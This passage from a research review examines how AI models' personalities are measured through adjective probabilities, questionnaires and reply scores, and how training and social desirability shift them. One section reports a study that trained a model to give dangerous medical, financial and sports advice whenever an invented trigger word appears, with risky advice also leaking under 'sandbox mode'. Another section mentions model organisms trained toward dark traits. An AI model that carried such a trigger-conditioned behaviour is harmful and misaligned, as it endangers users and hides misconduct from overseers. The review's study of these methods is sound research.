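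where m is the number of prompts in each group and r is the correlation between scores within a group. With six prompts per situation and a correlation of 0.8, the 48 prompts are worth about ten independent ones.

Near-identical paraphrases are the extreme case. Suppose a researcher makes ten copies of each prompt in the four-prompt example, changing only a comma or a contraction, and all the scores stay the same. With 40 prompts, the mean agreeableness is still 1.6, but the simple standard error falls from 0.51 to 0.14 although the researcher has learned nothing new. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases conceal error, while paraphrases that alter the task inflate it. Useful paraphrases are different sentences that a careful reader would accept as the same question.

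### Why repeating a prompt adds nothing

The model and the prompt together determine the log-probabilities, so rerunning a prompt gives the same numbers for the hundred adjectives, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Models that reason before they answer are an exception. Repetition helps when a researcher can see only written answers and has to estimate the probabilities from how often each answer appears.

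*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this shortcut with a moral questionnaire. Its prompts ask for a rating from 0 to 5, and it calculates the mean and variance of the rating directly from the probabilities of the six digits, without asking the same question repeatedly. That variance describes the possible ratings within one prompt, while the spread in a profile describes variation across prompts. For example, a model that gives "2" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each has a mean rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in that prompt. If it gave the same probabilities in every wording, its spread over prompts would be zero.

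*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that scores on two personality questionnaires were very stable across repeated runs and temperature settings, while scores on depression and anxiety scales were much less stable. Repeating runs and changing the temperature don't test whether a different wording would have given different scores.

Kishore illustrates the gap with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models. When one model rated the texts five times with the same prompt, its agreement with itself was between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient, which measures how well scores would carry over to other acceptable prompts and models, was only 0.74 for a single rating. Five repetitions raised it to 0.78, whereas one rating with each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. These numbers follow from the variances Kishore chose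 for the simulation, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence of how real models behave.

### Traits as distributions of states

People's personalities also vary from moment to moment. In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of states, meaning the ways a person acts and feels over short periods. An extravert is then someone who is often talkative and energetic but sometimes quiet, and both the mean and the spread of the distribution are part of the person's description.

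The evidence comes from studies that question people repeatedly during their daily lives. *How Stable, Really?* describes several by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, in which participants used adjectives to rate their behaviour over the previous half hour. The same person's ratings varied more over time than ratings differed between people. But a person's score on an ordinary trait questionnaire predicted their average rating well.

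Psychologists express this with the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites between-person shares of variance of 0.18 to 0.33 for the Big Five, so at least two-thirds of the variance is within people. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found shares of 0.16 for extraversion and 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism over six days. People varied most in extraversion (average standard deviation 1.35) and least in agreeableness (1.01). The study suggests that part of this difference comes from the words, because ratings of "quiet" and "talkative" change more readily with the moment than ratings of "distrustful" and "trusting". If a model's scores spread more for extraversion than for agreeableness, the adjectives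 might likewise be the reason.

A single rating hides this variability. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* gives the example of someone who is unsociable at work but very sociable with friends, and who has to compromise when asked how well "sociable" fits. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that two people whose behavior varies by different amounts may then choose the same number, and a researcher will think they are alike. The two means of 1.6 have the same problem.

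*Personas Are Not People* (2026) puts the idea into a short equation and applies it to people and language models:

behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

For an adjective profile, the mean over the prompt set estimates the stable level, the differences between situation averages estimate the response to the situation, and the differences between wordings within a situation serve as the noise. Using every wording in every situation lets us separate the effects of situation and wording, while a set of unrelated prompts gives only the total spread.

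We can't safely assume that most of a model's spread is a response to the situation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) calls language models "state-blind". According to the summary of its results in *Personas Are Not People*, 72% to 74% of the variance in a collection of Reddit posts was within persons, but models told to play a persona did not track changes in context. *Personas Are Not People* also cites a study in which one personality prompt led to different behaviour in four conversational settings. So models can react to the setting, though perhaps not in the way a person would.

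The comparison with people is also limited because Fleeson's participants met situations about as often as they occur in ordinary life, whereas a researcher chooses the prompts for a model. Adding ten hostile conversations to the set could double a model's spread without any change in the model, so spreads are comparable only between models given the same prompts. It is also not known whether a model's spread is a stable characteristic, as a person's is. To check, a researcher could randomly split the situations into two halves, calculate each model's spread in both, and see whether the models rank in the same order.

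### How stable questionnaire profiles are

Song and colleagues argue that measures based on probabilities are less sensitive to changes in the prompt than a model's ratings of itself, citing experiments by Kauf and colleagues on plausible and implausible sentences. Nobody has reported the spread of adjective scores for "I", so the best available numbers come from other kinds of measurement.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on three darker traits, including narcissism. They collected over two million responses. The models received the questions one at a time, usually with the earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. The researchers asked the questions in 250 random orders and, in a separate test, used 100 paraphrases of each question.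 The main comparisons covered 23 of the models and used a temperature of 0, so random sampling did not cause the variation in their answers.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. These standard deviations seem to be for single questions, since Tosato and colleagues define their measure of variability that way. A trait score averages about nine questions, so it would vary less unless the answers rose and fell together. The researchers suspect that some of the large models' consistency is a ceiling effect. Larger models gave more extreme ratings, and an answer already at 5 can't go higher.

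Some of these results apply to adjectives more than others. Question order can't affect an adjective score, because each word gets a separate run, but paraphrasing still can. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering did. Replacing items about human life with items suited to a chatbot did not significantly change the variability, so questions that don't suit a chatbot were probably not the main cause.

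A high probability for an answer doesn't show that a model will answer consistently. When models reasoned before answering, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run, even though they usually gave each answer a higher probability. A model can therefore put 99% of its probability on a single adjective in every prompt, even if that adjective differs from one prompt to the next.

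Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) asked in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* whether further training makes questionnaire scores steadier. They trained five models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles. The models then took a questionnaire in three formats, with instructions to answer as someone high or low on each trait, so the scores describe induced profiles rather than the models' default self-descriptions.

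Variability fell by about 15% to 33%. For GPT-3.5 with numbered answers, it went from 1.80 to 1.23. The paper calls these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. Variances are more plausible, because a standard deviation of 1.8 on a five-point scale would mean that nearly every answer was a 1 or a 5. If they are variances, GPT-3.5's standard deviation fell by only 17%. The calculation also pooled all 32 combinations of high and low traits, so part of the drop may have occurred because the trained models responded less to their assigned profiles.

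Models with less variable answers were not more accurate. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have no variability, but it would match at most one of the 32 profiles. The best models matched 3 complete profiles, where guessing would match 1 on average, and one of them had not been trained on the essays. Guessing would match 3 or more about 8% of the time, and Rajput and colleagues tested dozens of combinations of model and training method.

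Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the problem by measuring a model's internal activity. Their method, published in January 2026, has four steps for each trait:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait strongly, to avoid it, and to behave neutrally, and record the average internal activity in each condition.
2. Draw a line from the "avoid" average to the "show" average, and find how far along it the neutral average lies, as a fraction c between 0 and 1.
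3. Have another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the trait in the "avoid" and "show" answers from 0 to 100.
4. Calculate the trait score as the "avoid" rating + c × (the "show" rating − the "avoid" rating).

If the two ratings are 10 and 90 and c is 0.4, the score is 42. Ma and colleagues compared this method with two questionnaires and with ratings of the model's open-ended answers, using ten sets of prompts for each. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the ten sets for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

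| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open-ended answers | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
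| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

The activity-based scores vary least for every trait, though for agreeableness the rounded figure is the same as for open-ended answers. The comparison is slightly uneven because Ma and colleagues reworded the same items for the questionnaires but used different questions about the same trait for the other two methods. Some of the stability may also come from the calculation, which places each score between two ratings of deliberately extreme behaviour.

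A bigger problem is that the means depend on the method. Extraversion is 43 by one method and 67 by another, a gap almost ten times the smallest spread in that row. Rewording the prompts within one method does not reveal this gap. An adjective profile could have the same problem, with a tiny spread around its mean even though another reasonable method would give a different mean.

Ma and colleagues also note that traits with low means, such as neuroticism and extraversion, had larger standard deviations, which they interpret as greater uncertainty about weak traits. A simpler explanation is that a score of 95 out of 100 has little room to rise. The same ceiling may make the large models in the study by Tosato and colleagues look more consistent than they are. Adjective scores have no fixed maximum, so their spread can't shrink for this reason. A model that describes itself as extremely agreeable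 could still vary widely in how extreme its scores are.

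## How training and social desirability shape the profile

There are two obvious explanations for an assistant's adjective profile that shows high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. Developers train assistants on examples of patient, careful, even-tempered replies, so the model may have learned that "I" refers to a character of that kind. But "kind", "organized" and "relaxed" are also compliments, and the model may assign higher probabilities to compliments about itself, whatever trait they belong to. In people, psychologists call this socially desirable responding, which means giving the answer others would approve of instead of the accurate one.

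The explanations overlap, since developers reward replies that people like, but they predict different results for extraversion and openness. A general preference for compliments should raise both traits, because "energetic" and "imaginative" are compliments too, whereas a model that has learned the character of a dependable assistant need not be outgoing or artistic. Among words for the same pole of a trait, only a preference for compliments predicts that the more flattering word will gain more.

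Nobody appears to have run either test on the log-probabilities of adjectives describing the model itself. The evidence comes from questionnaires, multiple-choice scenarios and forced choices.

### How favourable each adjective is

Both tests require a desirability rating for each word. *An English list of trait words* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) provides ratings for 500 trait adjectives. About 200 native English speakers in the United States rated each word from −3 (extremely socially undesirable) to +3 (extremely socially desirable), according to what society values. "Trustworthy" had the highest rating (2.69) and "racist" the lowest (−2.70). Two of the five most desirable words, "helpful" (2.55) and "kind" (2.50), mark high agreeableness on Goldberg's list.

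A separate group rated how positive each word was for them personally, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.99. One of the few exceptions is "introverted", which people rated as neutral for themselves (0.06) but undesirable in society (−0.54). Desirable words are slightly more common in English, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 in two frequency counts. Frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variance in desirability, so correcting for it leaves most of the problem.

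These desirability ratings are for traits in people. Being "bold" may be more desirable in a neighbour than in software that can delete files, so a researcher might collect a second set of ratings for "an AI assistant".

Language models can reproduce the human ratings. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 100 of the 500 adjectives for desirability, and each model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. Much of this agreement comes from telling desirable words from undesirable ones. Few of the 500 words are neutral, so a rater who only sorted them into those two groups would reach a correlation of about 0.9. Still, the models clearly have the information needed to answer in a desirable way. A model could also rate any of Goldberg's adjectives that are missing from the human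 list, preferably a different model from the one being profiled.

### Honest answers and good impressions

The main experiment by Okada and colleagues used questionnaire statements. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a really good impression. The researchers estimated trait scores with item response theory, a statistical method that allows some statements to reflect a trait more strongly than others. For each trait they then calculated

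effect of the instruction = mean shift in the trait score / standard deviation of the shifts

over the 50 invented people, reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive effect always means a more desirable profile. The effect can be large even when the shift is small, as long as nearly everyone shifts by the same amount. A mean shift of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect of 2.

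When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the instruction made the profile significantly more desirable in all 45 combinations of model and trait. The effects were about as large as those in studies of people told to fake a good impression.

The researchers then presented the same statements as 30 pairs, and the models indicated which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were similarly desirable, based on average ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 1 to 9. For example, "Respect others" was paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties" (both 1.03). Ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

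However, matching makes it hard to detect a uniform shift across traits. In each of the 30 pairs, both statements describe the favourable end of their traits or both describe the unfavourable end, counting calm as favourable. A choice between respecting others and staying calm shows which of the two fits better, but not whether both fit well. If a model became more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm by equal amounts, most of the change would cancel within the pairs, whether it reflected socially desirable answering or a real difference in the character described. This may explain part of the improvement from 45 significant shifts to 4.

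Okada and colleagues checked that the paired format still recovered the invented people's profiles. Most correlations with the true scores were at least 0.5, though they were often lower than those from ordinary ratings. These correlations don't show whether the format recovered absolute trait levels. If the five traits were independent, scores that recorded only how each trait compared with a person's own average would still correlate with the true scores at about 0.9.

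The experiment also measured how far instructions can shift a profile. The models never described themselves without an assigned character, so the results don't show how much of an assistant's usual profile comes from social desirability.

### Adjusting adjective scores for desirability

Carrying the idea over to adjectives is simple, because every word already has a corrected log-probability. One way is regression. The researcher fits a line that predicts each word's corrected score from its desirability rating, and keeps what the line doesn't explain. For a trait score, this amounts to

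adjusted trait score = trait score − b × (mean desirability of high-pole words − mean desirability of low-pole words)

where b is the slope, the increase in log-probability for each extra point of desirability. The invented example below uses a slope of 0.4, which means that each point makes a word about 1.5 times as likely.

| Trait | Trait score | Desirability gap | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
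| Agreeableness | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Extraversion | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Neuroticism | −1.6 | −3.0 | −0.4 |

Most of the agreeableness disappears, and a model that looked slightly outgoing now looks slightly reserved given how flattering the words are.

The result depends on how the researcher estimates the slope. Suppose a model's log-probabilities are 1 higher for every agreeable word and 1 lower for every disagreeable word, and desirability has no effect within either group. A line fitted through all the words will still slope upwards because agreeable words are more desirable, so adjusting for desirability will remove much of the agreeableness.

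The remedy is to give each of the ten poles its own constant:

corrected score = constant for the word's pole + b × desirability + error

The slope then depends only on comparisons within a pole, such as whether the model gives a higher probability to the more flattering of two words for a talkative person. In the example with no such tendency, b is zero and the agreeableness score stays at 2. The estimate is noisier, however, because desirability varies less within a pole than across the whole list. The more desirable words at a pole may also be better markers of the trait, which would inflate the slope. Reporting the unadjusted score along with both adjusted versions shows how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

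The other way is to compare matched words. Once the whole list has been scored, the researcher can subtract any word's score from any other's without writing new prompts. The most useful pairs would compare opposite poles of one trait, for example "introverted" and an equally undesirable word for outgoing people. That should be possible for extraversion, where some words at both poles are close to neutral. It would not work for the extremes of agreeableness, because no word for a disagreeable person is likely to be as desirable as "kind". Pairing "kind" with an equally desirable word for conscientiousness avoids that problem but measures agreeableness only relative to conscientiousness, so the two traits can cancel out, as in the questionnaire pairs.

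The system prompts in an adjective prompt set could also include the instruction to make a good impression. If the profile barely changed, the model's usual self-description might already be as flattering as it can make it, or the instruction might have little effect on adjective probabilities. Instructing the model to give an unflattering but honest description would help distinguish these explanations.

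### What assistant training changes

The most detailed comparison of models before and after assistant training uses TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They started with 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. With help from GPT-4, they turned these into 8,000 everyday situations, each with four responses, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. Two psychologists checked 200 responses and identified the intended level 97.5% of the time.

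TRAIT calculates its score from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over two orders of the options. The score runs from 0 to 100, and random choices would give about 50. Like the adjective method, TRAIT uses probabilities, but it measures the probability of choosing an action rather than of a word describing the model.

On average, five assistant models scored higher than four base models on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7). They scored lower on openness (56.3 against 67.8), extraversion (32.8 against 46.9) and the three dark traits (9.3 against 27.0). The groups aren't well matched, since the assistants include GPT-4 and Claude while the base models are all small. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the change in points between three base models and assistants trained from them.

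| Trait | Favourable direction | Llama 2 7B to Tulu 2 | Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version | Llama 3 8B to its instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | up | −8.2 | −22 | −17 |
| Conscientiousness | up | +10.4 | +2 | +3 |
| Extraversion | up | −22.9 | −9 | −13 |
| Agreeableness | up | +22.9 | −2 | +6 |
| Neuroticism | down | −16.5 | +18 | +14 |

Extraversion and openness fell in all three pairs, even though the high end of each trait is the favourable one, so a general preference for favourable answers can't explain the drop. Lee and colleagues point out that the overall pattern resembles what people want in a teaching assistant, which fits better with the idea of a learned role.

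The expected rise in agreeableness is much less consistent. It was large only for Llama 2, whose base version scored 53, close to what guessing would give, so some of the increase may reflect improvement at answering multiple-choice questions. The base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 already scored above 70, and training changed those scores little. Neuroticism rose in those two pairs, which neither explanation predicts, though it stayed well below 50.

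The extraversion result also has a more ordinary explanation. In one TRAIT question, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful, and the user asks what to do. Recommending solitary walks counts as low extraversion, but an attentive assistant would suggest the same thing even if its character were outgoing. An adjective prompt avoids this problem because "reserved" describes the speaker.

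Tulu 2 went through two stages of training, so Lee and colleagues could compare their effects. Nearly all the changes came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate example replies. The second stage, which trained it to favour the better of two replies, moved no Big Five score by more than 2.7 points. The researchers also used a classifier to count text typical of high and low levels of each trait in the training data. For seven of the eight traits, the balance in the first stage's data pointed in the same direction as the change in the model. But the size of the imbalance didn't match the size of the change, as openness had by far the most lopsided data and the smallest change.

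*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models rate themselves as more open on questionnaires than base models do, the opposite of TRAIT's finding. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that agreeableness and two caring values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 rating points on average. Across the same four pairs, the average rank correlation between the trait profile from the questionnaire and the one from the probabilities of prewritten replies fell from 0.53 in the base models to 0.28 in the tuned ones. Training seems to have changed the models' self-ratings differently from the probabilities of those replies, but this estimate is rough because it rests on four pairs and five traits.

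Training can also change a model's choices a great deal while barely moving its Big Five scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations cut the rate of misaligned choices on a test of AI dilemmas from 45% to 9%. TRAIT scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy also fell, but the Big Five scores, which come from questions about everyday matters such as hobbies and chores, hardly differed between mixtures.

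To test these findings with adjectives, a researcher would score the same prompts in a base model and its instruction-tuned version and calculate

effect of training = (score for "I" − score for other people) after training − the same difference before training

The base model's prompt has to establish that the speaker is an AI assistant, or the comparison will mix a change in character with a change of speaker. Results that agree with TRAIT would show higher conscientiousness and lower extraversion and openness. If the change came mainly from a preference for complimentary adjectives, all five traits would move in the favourable direction, the within-pole slope would increase, and adjusting for desirability would remove most of the change.

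### A learned word that changes the scores

Training can give one model two profiles. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added an invented word to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. They wanted to see whether a model could learn to confine bad behaviour to conversations marked with that word. The training had three stages:

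1. The model learned to predict documents in which AI systems behave badly in a mode named by the new word, and normally outside it.
2. It learned to act as an assistant from 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mentioned the word.
3. It learned from about 18,000 conversations to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, always with the word in the system prompt.

In the third stage, the researchers made five versions with different writing styles, such as German and Shakespearean English, and tested each on TRAIT with and without the word in the system prompt. This time the score was the share of properly formatted responses that chose an option typical of a high level of the trait.

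Adding the word raised the model's scores on all three dark traits from low to near the top of the scale. It also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness, raised extraversion and neuroticism, and had little effect on openness. For every trait except openness, the direction of change was the same in all five versions.

Extraversion is again the informative trait, because it rose while agreeableness fell. If the word had only switched the model from favourable answers to unfavourable ones, both should have fallen. The rise fits a switch from a careful assistant to a reckless one, but the model had just learned to recommend dangerous sports, so it may have chosen adventurous options for that reason alone.

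The third stage probably did most to attach this behaviour to the word. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models whose first-stage documents linked the word to harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking. Those models gave harmful advice about as often when the word was present. The main model also gave risky advice without the invented word. It did so in 21% of cases with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". Adding "in sandbox mode" raised this to 38%, and adding "in quarantine mode" raised it to 51%.

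An adjective profile measured only on prompts without the word would miss the second profile entirely. Mixing equal numbers of prompts with and without the word could give a middling mean and a large spread that describe neither profile. The adjective results would agree with the TRAIT results only if the word made adjectives such as "careless", "rude", "energetic" and "anxious" more likely for "I", and by more than for other people. If it didn't, the two measurements could both be correct, because a model can recommend reckless actions and still describe itself as careful.

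Self-ratings can also change after narrow training, though not always on the intended trait. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic scored higher on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire than the original models. Both scored highest on Machiavellianism (3.96 and 3.81, up from 2.73 before training), so someone reading only the questionnaire results would have misidentified the trained trait.

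### What a model would prefer to be

A third possibility is that a flattering self-description could reflect an ideal. A shy person may want to be outgoing, so asking what they want to be like gives a different answer from asking what they are like. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) studied the ideals of four models by asking which of two qualities a future update to them should improve. The questions covered every pair of 32 qualities adapted from psychological scales on topics such as self-esteem, identity and moral self-image. Asking about each pair in both orders, with eight versions of the question, produced 31,744 responses.

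Honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average, and caring about the people the model works with won 80.2%. Clarity about its own preferences came third, at 79.8%. Pride came last, at 9.7%, and the eight self-esteem qualities together averaged 25.5%. But honesty's win rate varied by 48 percentage points between models, and was only 50% for Qwen 3.8. Qwen's rate rose to 77.4% when improving one quality meant reducing the other.

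These numbers are not trait scores. A model might choose honesty because it already describes itself as honest and favors that trait, or because it describes itself as not honest enough. Yazan notes the same ambiguity for self-esteem, which may have come last because the models treated their self-esteem as already sufficient. The choices also depended on who would receive the update. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7% of its comparisons for itself but 37.1% for another AI assistant.

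The study still doesn't control for social desirability, because all 32 qualities are positive but not equally so. It included no base models, so it can't show which preferences came from assistant training. For two of the four models, nearly half of the pairs with a clear winner in one order had the opposite winner in the other. Counting these pairs as ties keeps the order from favouring either quality, but the reversals mean that many of the individual preferences were weak.

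The adjective method can separate self-descriptions from ideals by scoring the same words after "I am very" and "I would like to be more", each with its own baseline for other people. If "organized" scores high after the first and low after the second, the model describes itself as organized but not as wanting to be more so. If a profile averages over both kinds of sentence, a high agreeableness score could reflect either the assistant's character or its aspirations.

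## Whether the profile predicts behaviour

Psychologists check a personality measure by comparing people's scores with their other self-descriptions, with observers' judgements of them, and with their later behaviour. A model's adjective profile could pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a model might give "careful" a high probability in every prompt, rate itself as careful on a questionnaire, and still delete files without asking.

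Nobody appears to have run any of the three checks on the log-probabilities of adjectives after "I". Suh and colleagues showed that adjective probabilities can identify the traits of storytellers, but that tests how well a model describes other people. The evidence on self-descriptions comes from questionnaires, other kinds of ratings and, in one study, the probabilities of whole replies.

### Agreement with other self-descriptions

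Serapio-García and colleagues report the most favourable results. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires under the same 1,250 combinations of biography and wording, and checked whether, for example, a combination that produced a high extraversion score on the 300-item test also produced one on the 44-item test. For GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, the correlation between matching traits averaged 0.90. This was about 0.5 higher, on average, than the correlations between different traits, so the two models did more than give generally favourable or unfavourable answers. For the base models, the correlations between matching traits were between −0.01 and 0.05.

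The models also took 11 questionnaires on subjects that correlate with the Big Five in people, such as aggression, mood and creativity. In the largest Flan-PaLM, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. These results are respectable, but they all compare one self-description with another. They also compare characters played by one model, because only the biographies and wordings changed. A correlation of 0.90 shows that GPT-4o keeps a character consistent from one questionnaire to the next, but doesn't show that a model with a higher score than GPT-4o is more extraverted.

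A researcher could easily add adjective scores to this test by putting the same biographies before the adjective prompts and correlating the trait scores with the questionnaire scores. Even a high correlation would be modest evidence, because many questionnaire items contain a trait adjective, as in "I see myself as someone who is talkative".

When Contreras compared 25 models with one another, their self-descriptions agreed much less with their choices in scenarios. The questionnaire covered 12 habits of AI assistants, with 20 statements to rate and 5 four-option scenarios for each. The models' ranking by ratings was almost unrelated to their ranking by scenario choices for the same habit (average correlation −0.07).

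A self-description can also be consistent without being accurate. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposed traits, such as "orderly" and "chaotic". The researchers predicted each rating from the same model's other 463, using the correlations among people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. For instance, a model that calls itself reserved would be expected to call itself subdued too. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 for the twelve models the paper classes as closed-source, and at −0.03 to 0.49 for the ten it classes as open-source.

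Qwen2.5-32B had the highest consistency index in the open-source group, and its most prominent self-ratings included "traitorous", "lewd" and "demonic". Those ratings probably reflect how the model handled a scale from 0 to 100 more than how it behaves. The consistency index can show only that a set of ratings would make sense as a description of some character.

### Comparing self-ratings with replies

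Song and colleagues came closest to testing the idea behind the adjective method, that probabilities reveal more than ratings do. They studied eight downloadable models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Instead of adjectives, they scored five ready-made replies to each of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby.

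The link between replies and traits came from people. In earlier work, 681 participants had filled in personality and values questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. If people with higher agreeableness scores tended to identify with a reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30, the reply counted as agreeable. A model's score for a trait is then

score = average over questions of [average log P(reply | question) over the replies linked to the trait]

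Averaging within each question first stops a question with several agreeable replies from counting more than a question with one.

The two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly (an average correlation of 0.77), but the reply scores agreed with them much less (0.26 and 0.11). Agreement between replies and questionnaires also varied widely between models. For the longer questionnaire, the correlation with reply scores was 0.90 in the largest Qwen 3 model and −0.50 in the smaller one. These single-model figures are imprecise, but replies also agreed less with the questionnaires than the questionnaires did with each other when the test covered ten personal values. The two values questionnaires correlated at 0.74, and the replies correlated with them at 0.31 and 0.28.

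One possible explanation is that questionnaires and replies measure different things, in people as well as in models. Song and colleagues tested this by using four-fifths of the participants to link replies to traits, then checking those links on the rest. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement between the two in models as well.

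A reply's length and vocabulary directly affect its score, because the formula has no baseline and does not subtract a score for the trait's low pole. If a model gives each token a log-probability of about −1, a reply of 60 tokens scores about −60 and one of 90 tokens about −90, whatever traits they express. Averaging per token did not remove the gap in rankings, but length may have contributed to the finding that replies linked to the same trait had no more similar log-probabilities than replies grouped at random. On the 44-item questionnaire, by contrast, an item's trait accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' ratings.

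### Trait words that reveal the question

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because the items make it obvious what they measure. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. The connection is less obvious in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, though people's ratings link it to the same trait.

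To test this, they showed the models each item with a definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model picks out every correct match and nothing else. The average F1 was 0.83 for the 44-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the replies. They then rewrote the questionnaire to hide the trait words, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variance explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and the models' self-ratings moved somewhat closer to their reply scores.

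A trait adjective has the same problem in its purest form, because the word that names the trait is the whole item. Adjective scores share the content of a questionnaire and the calculation used for replies:

| | The model gives a rating | The researcher reads a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | questionnaires | trait adjectives |
| Reply to a user | not tested | ready-made replies |

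The study's main comparison was between questionnaires and ready-made replies, which differ in both content and scoring method. It can't show which difference caused the gap, so it doesn't support using probabilities for self-descriptions. The rewriting experiment is more informative because it changed only the content, and the models still gave ratings. The ratings moved closer to the reply scores, so some of the gap must come from wording that makes the trait obvious, and adjectives make it at least as obvious. Reading probabilities avoids the biases of a rating scale, but it doesn't stop a model from assigning higher probabilities to words that suit a good assistant.

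People also know what "talkative" means, and their questionnaire answers still predict some of their behaviour. Recognizing the trait distorts a score only if it leads the model to describe the expected character instead of its own. An experiment on personal values provides some evidence that this happens. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as members of groups, such as older people or people with right-wing views, and compared the changes with European survey data. Changes in the models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire matched the direction of real group differences in 62 of 80 cases. Changes in their replies matched in 40 of 80, the rate expected by chance, so the models were much better at describing a group's values than at replying as its members.

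A researcher could adapt the rewriting experiment to log-probabilities by scoring "I keep conversations going" as well as "I am talkative", each against a baseline for other people. If "I am talkative" scored above its baseline but "I keep conversations going" did not, the adjective score would be hard to take as evidence of behaviour.

### What human observers see

Friends often notice traits that a person misjudges, so psychologists compare self-ratings with ratings by others. Contreras did this for the five habits identified through the questionnaire, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 answers, and three language models rated all of them.

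Human and model judges agreed fairly well on how the 25 models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low figure, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

People judged guardedness most reliably, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' descriptions of themselves. People rated Llama 4 Maverick as far more guarded than average, although it described itself as slightly less so. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that is compatible with no relationship. Models that described themselves as verbose did not reliably write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

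These five habits are not Big Five traits, but self-descriptions should have predicted them more easily, because the items were about things assistants actually do. Adjectives such as "imaginative" and "moody" are therefore unlikely to predict behaviour much better.

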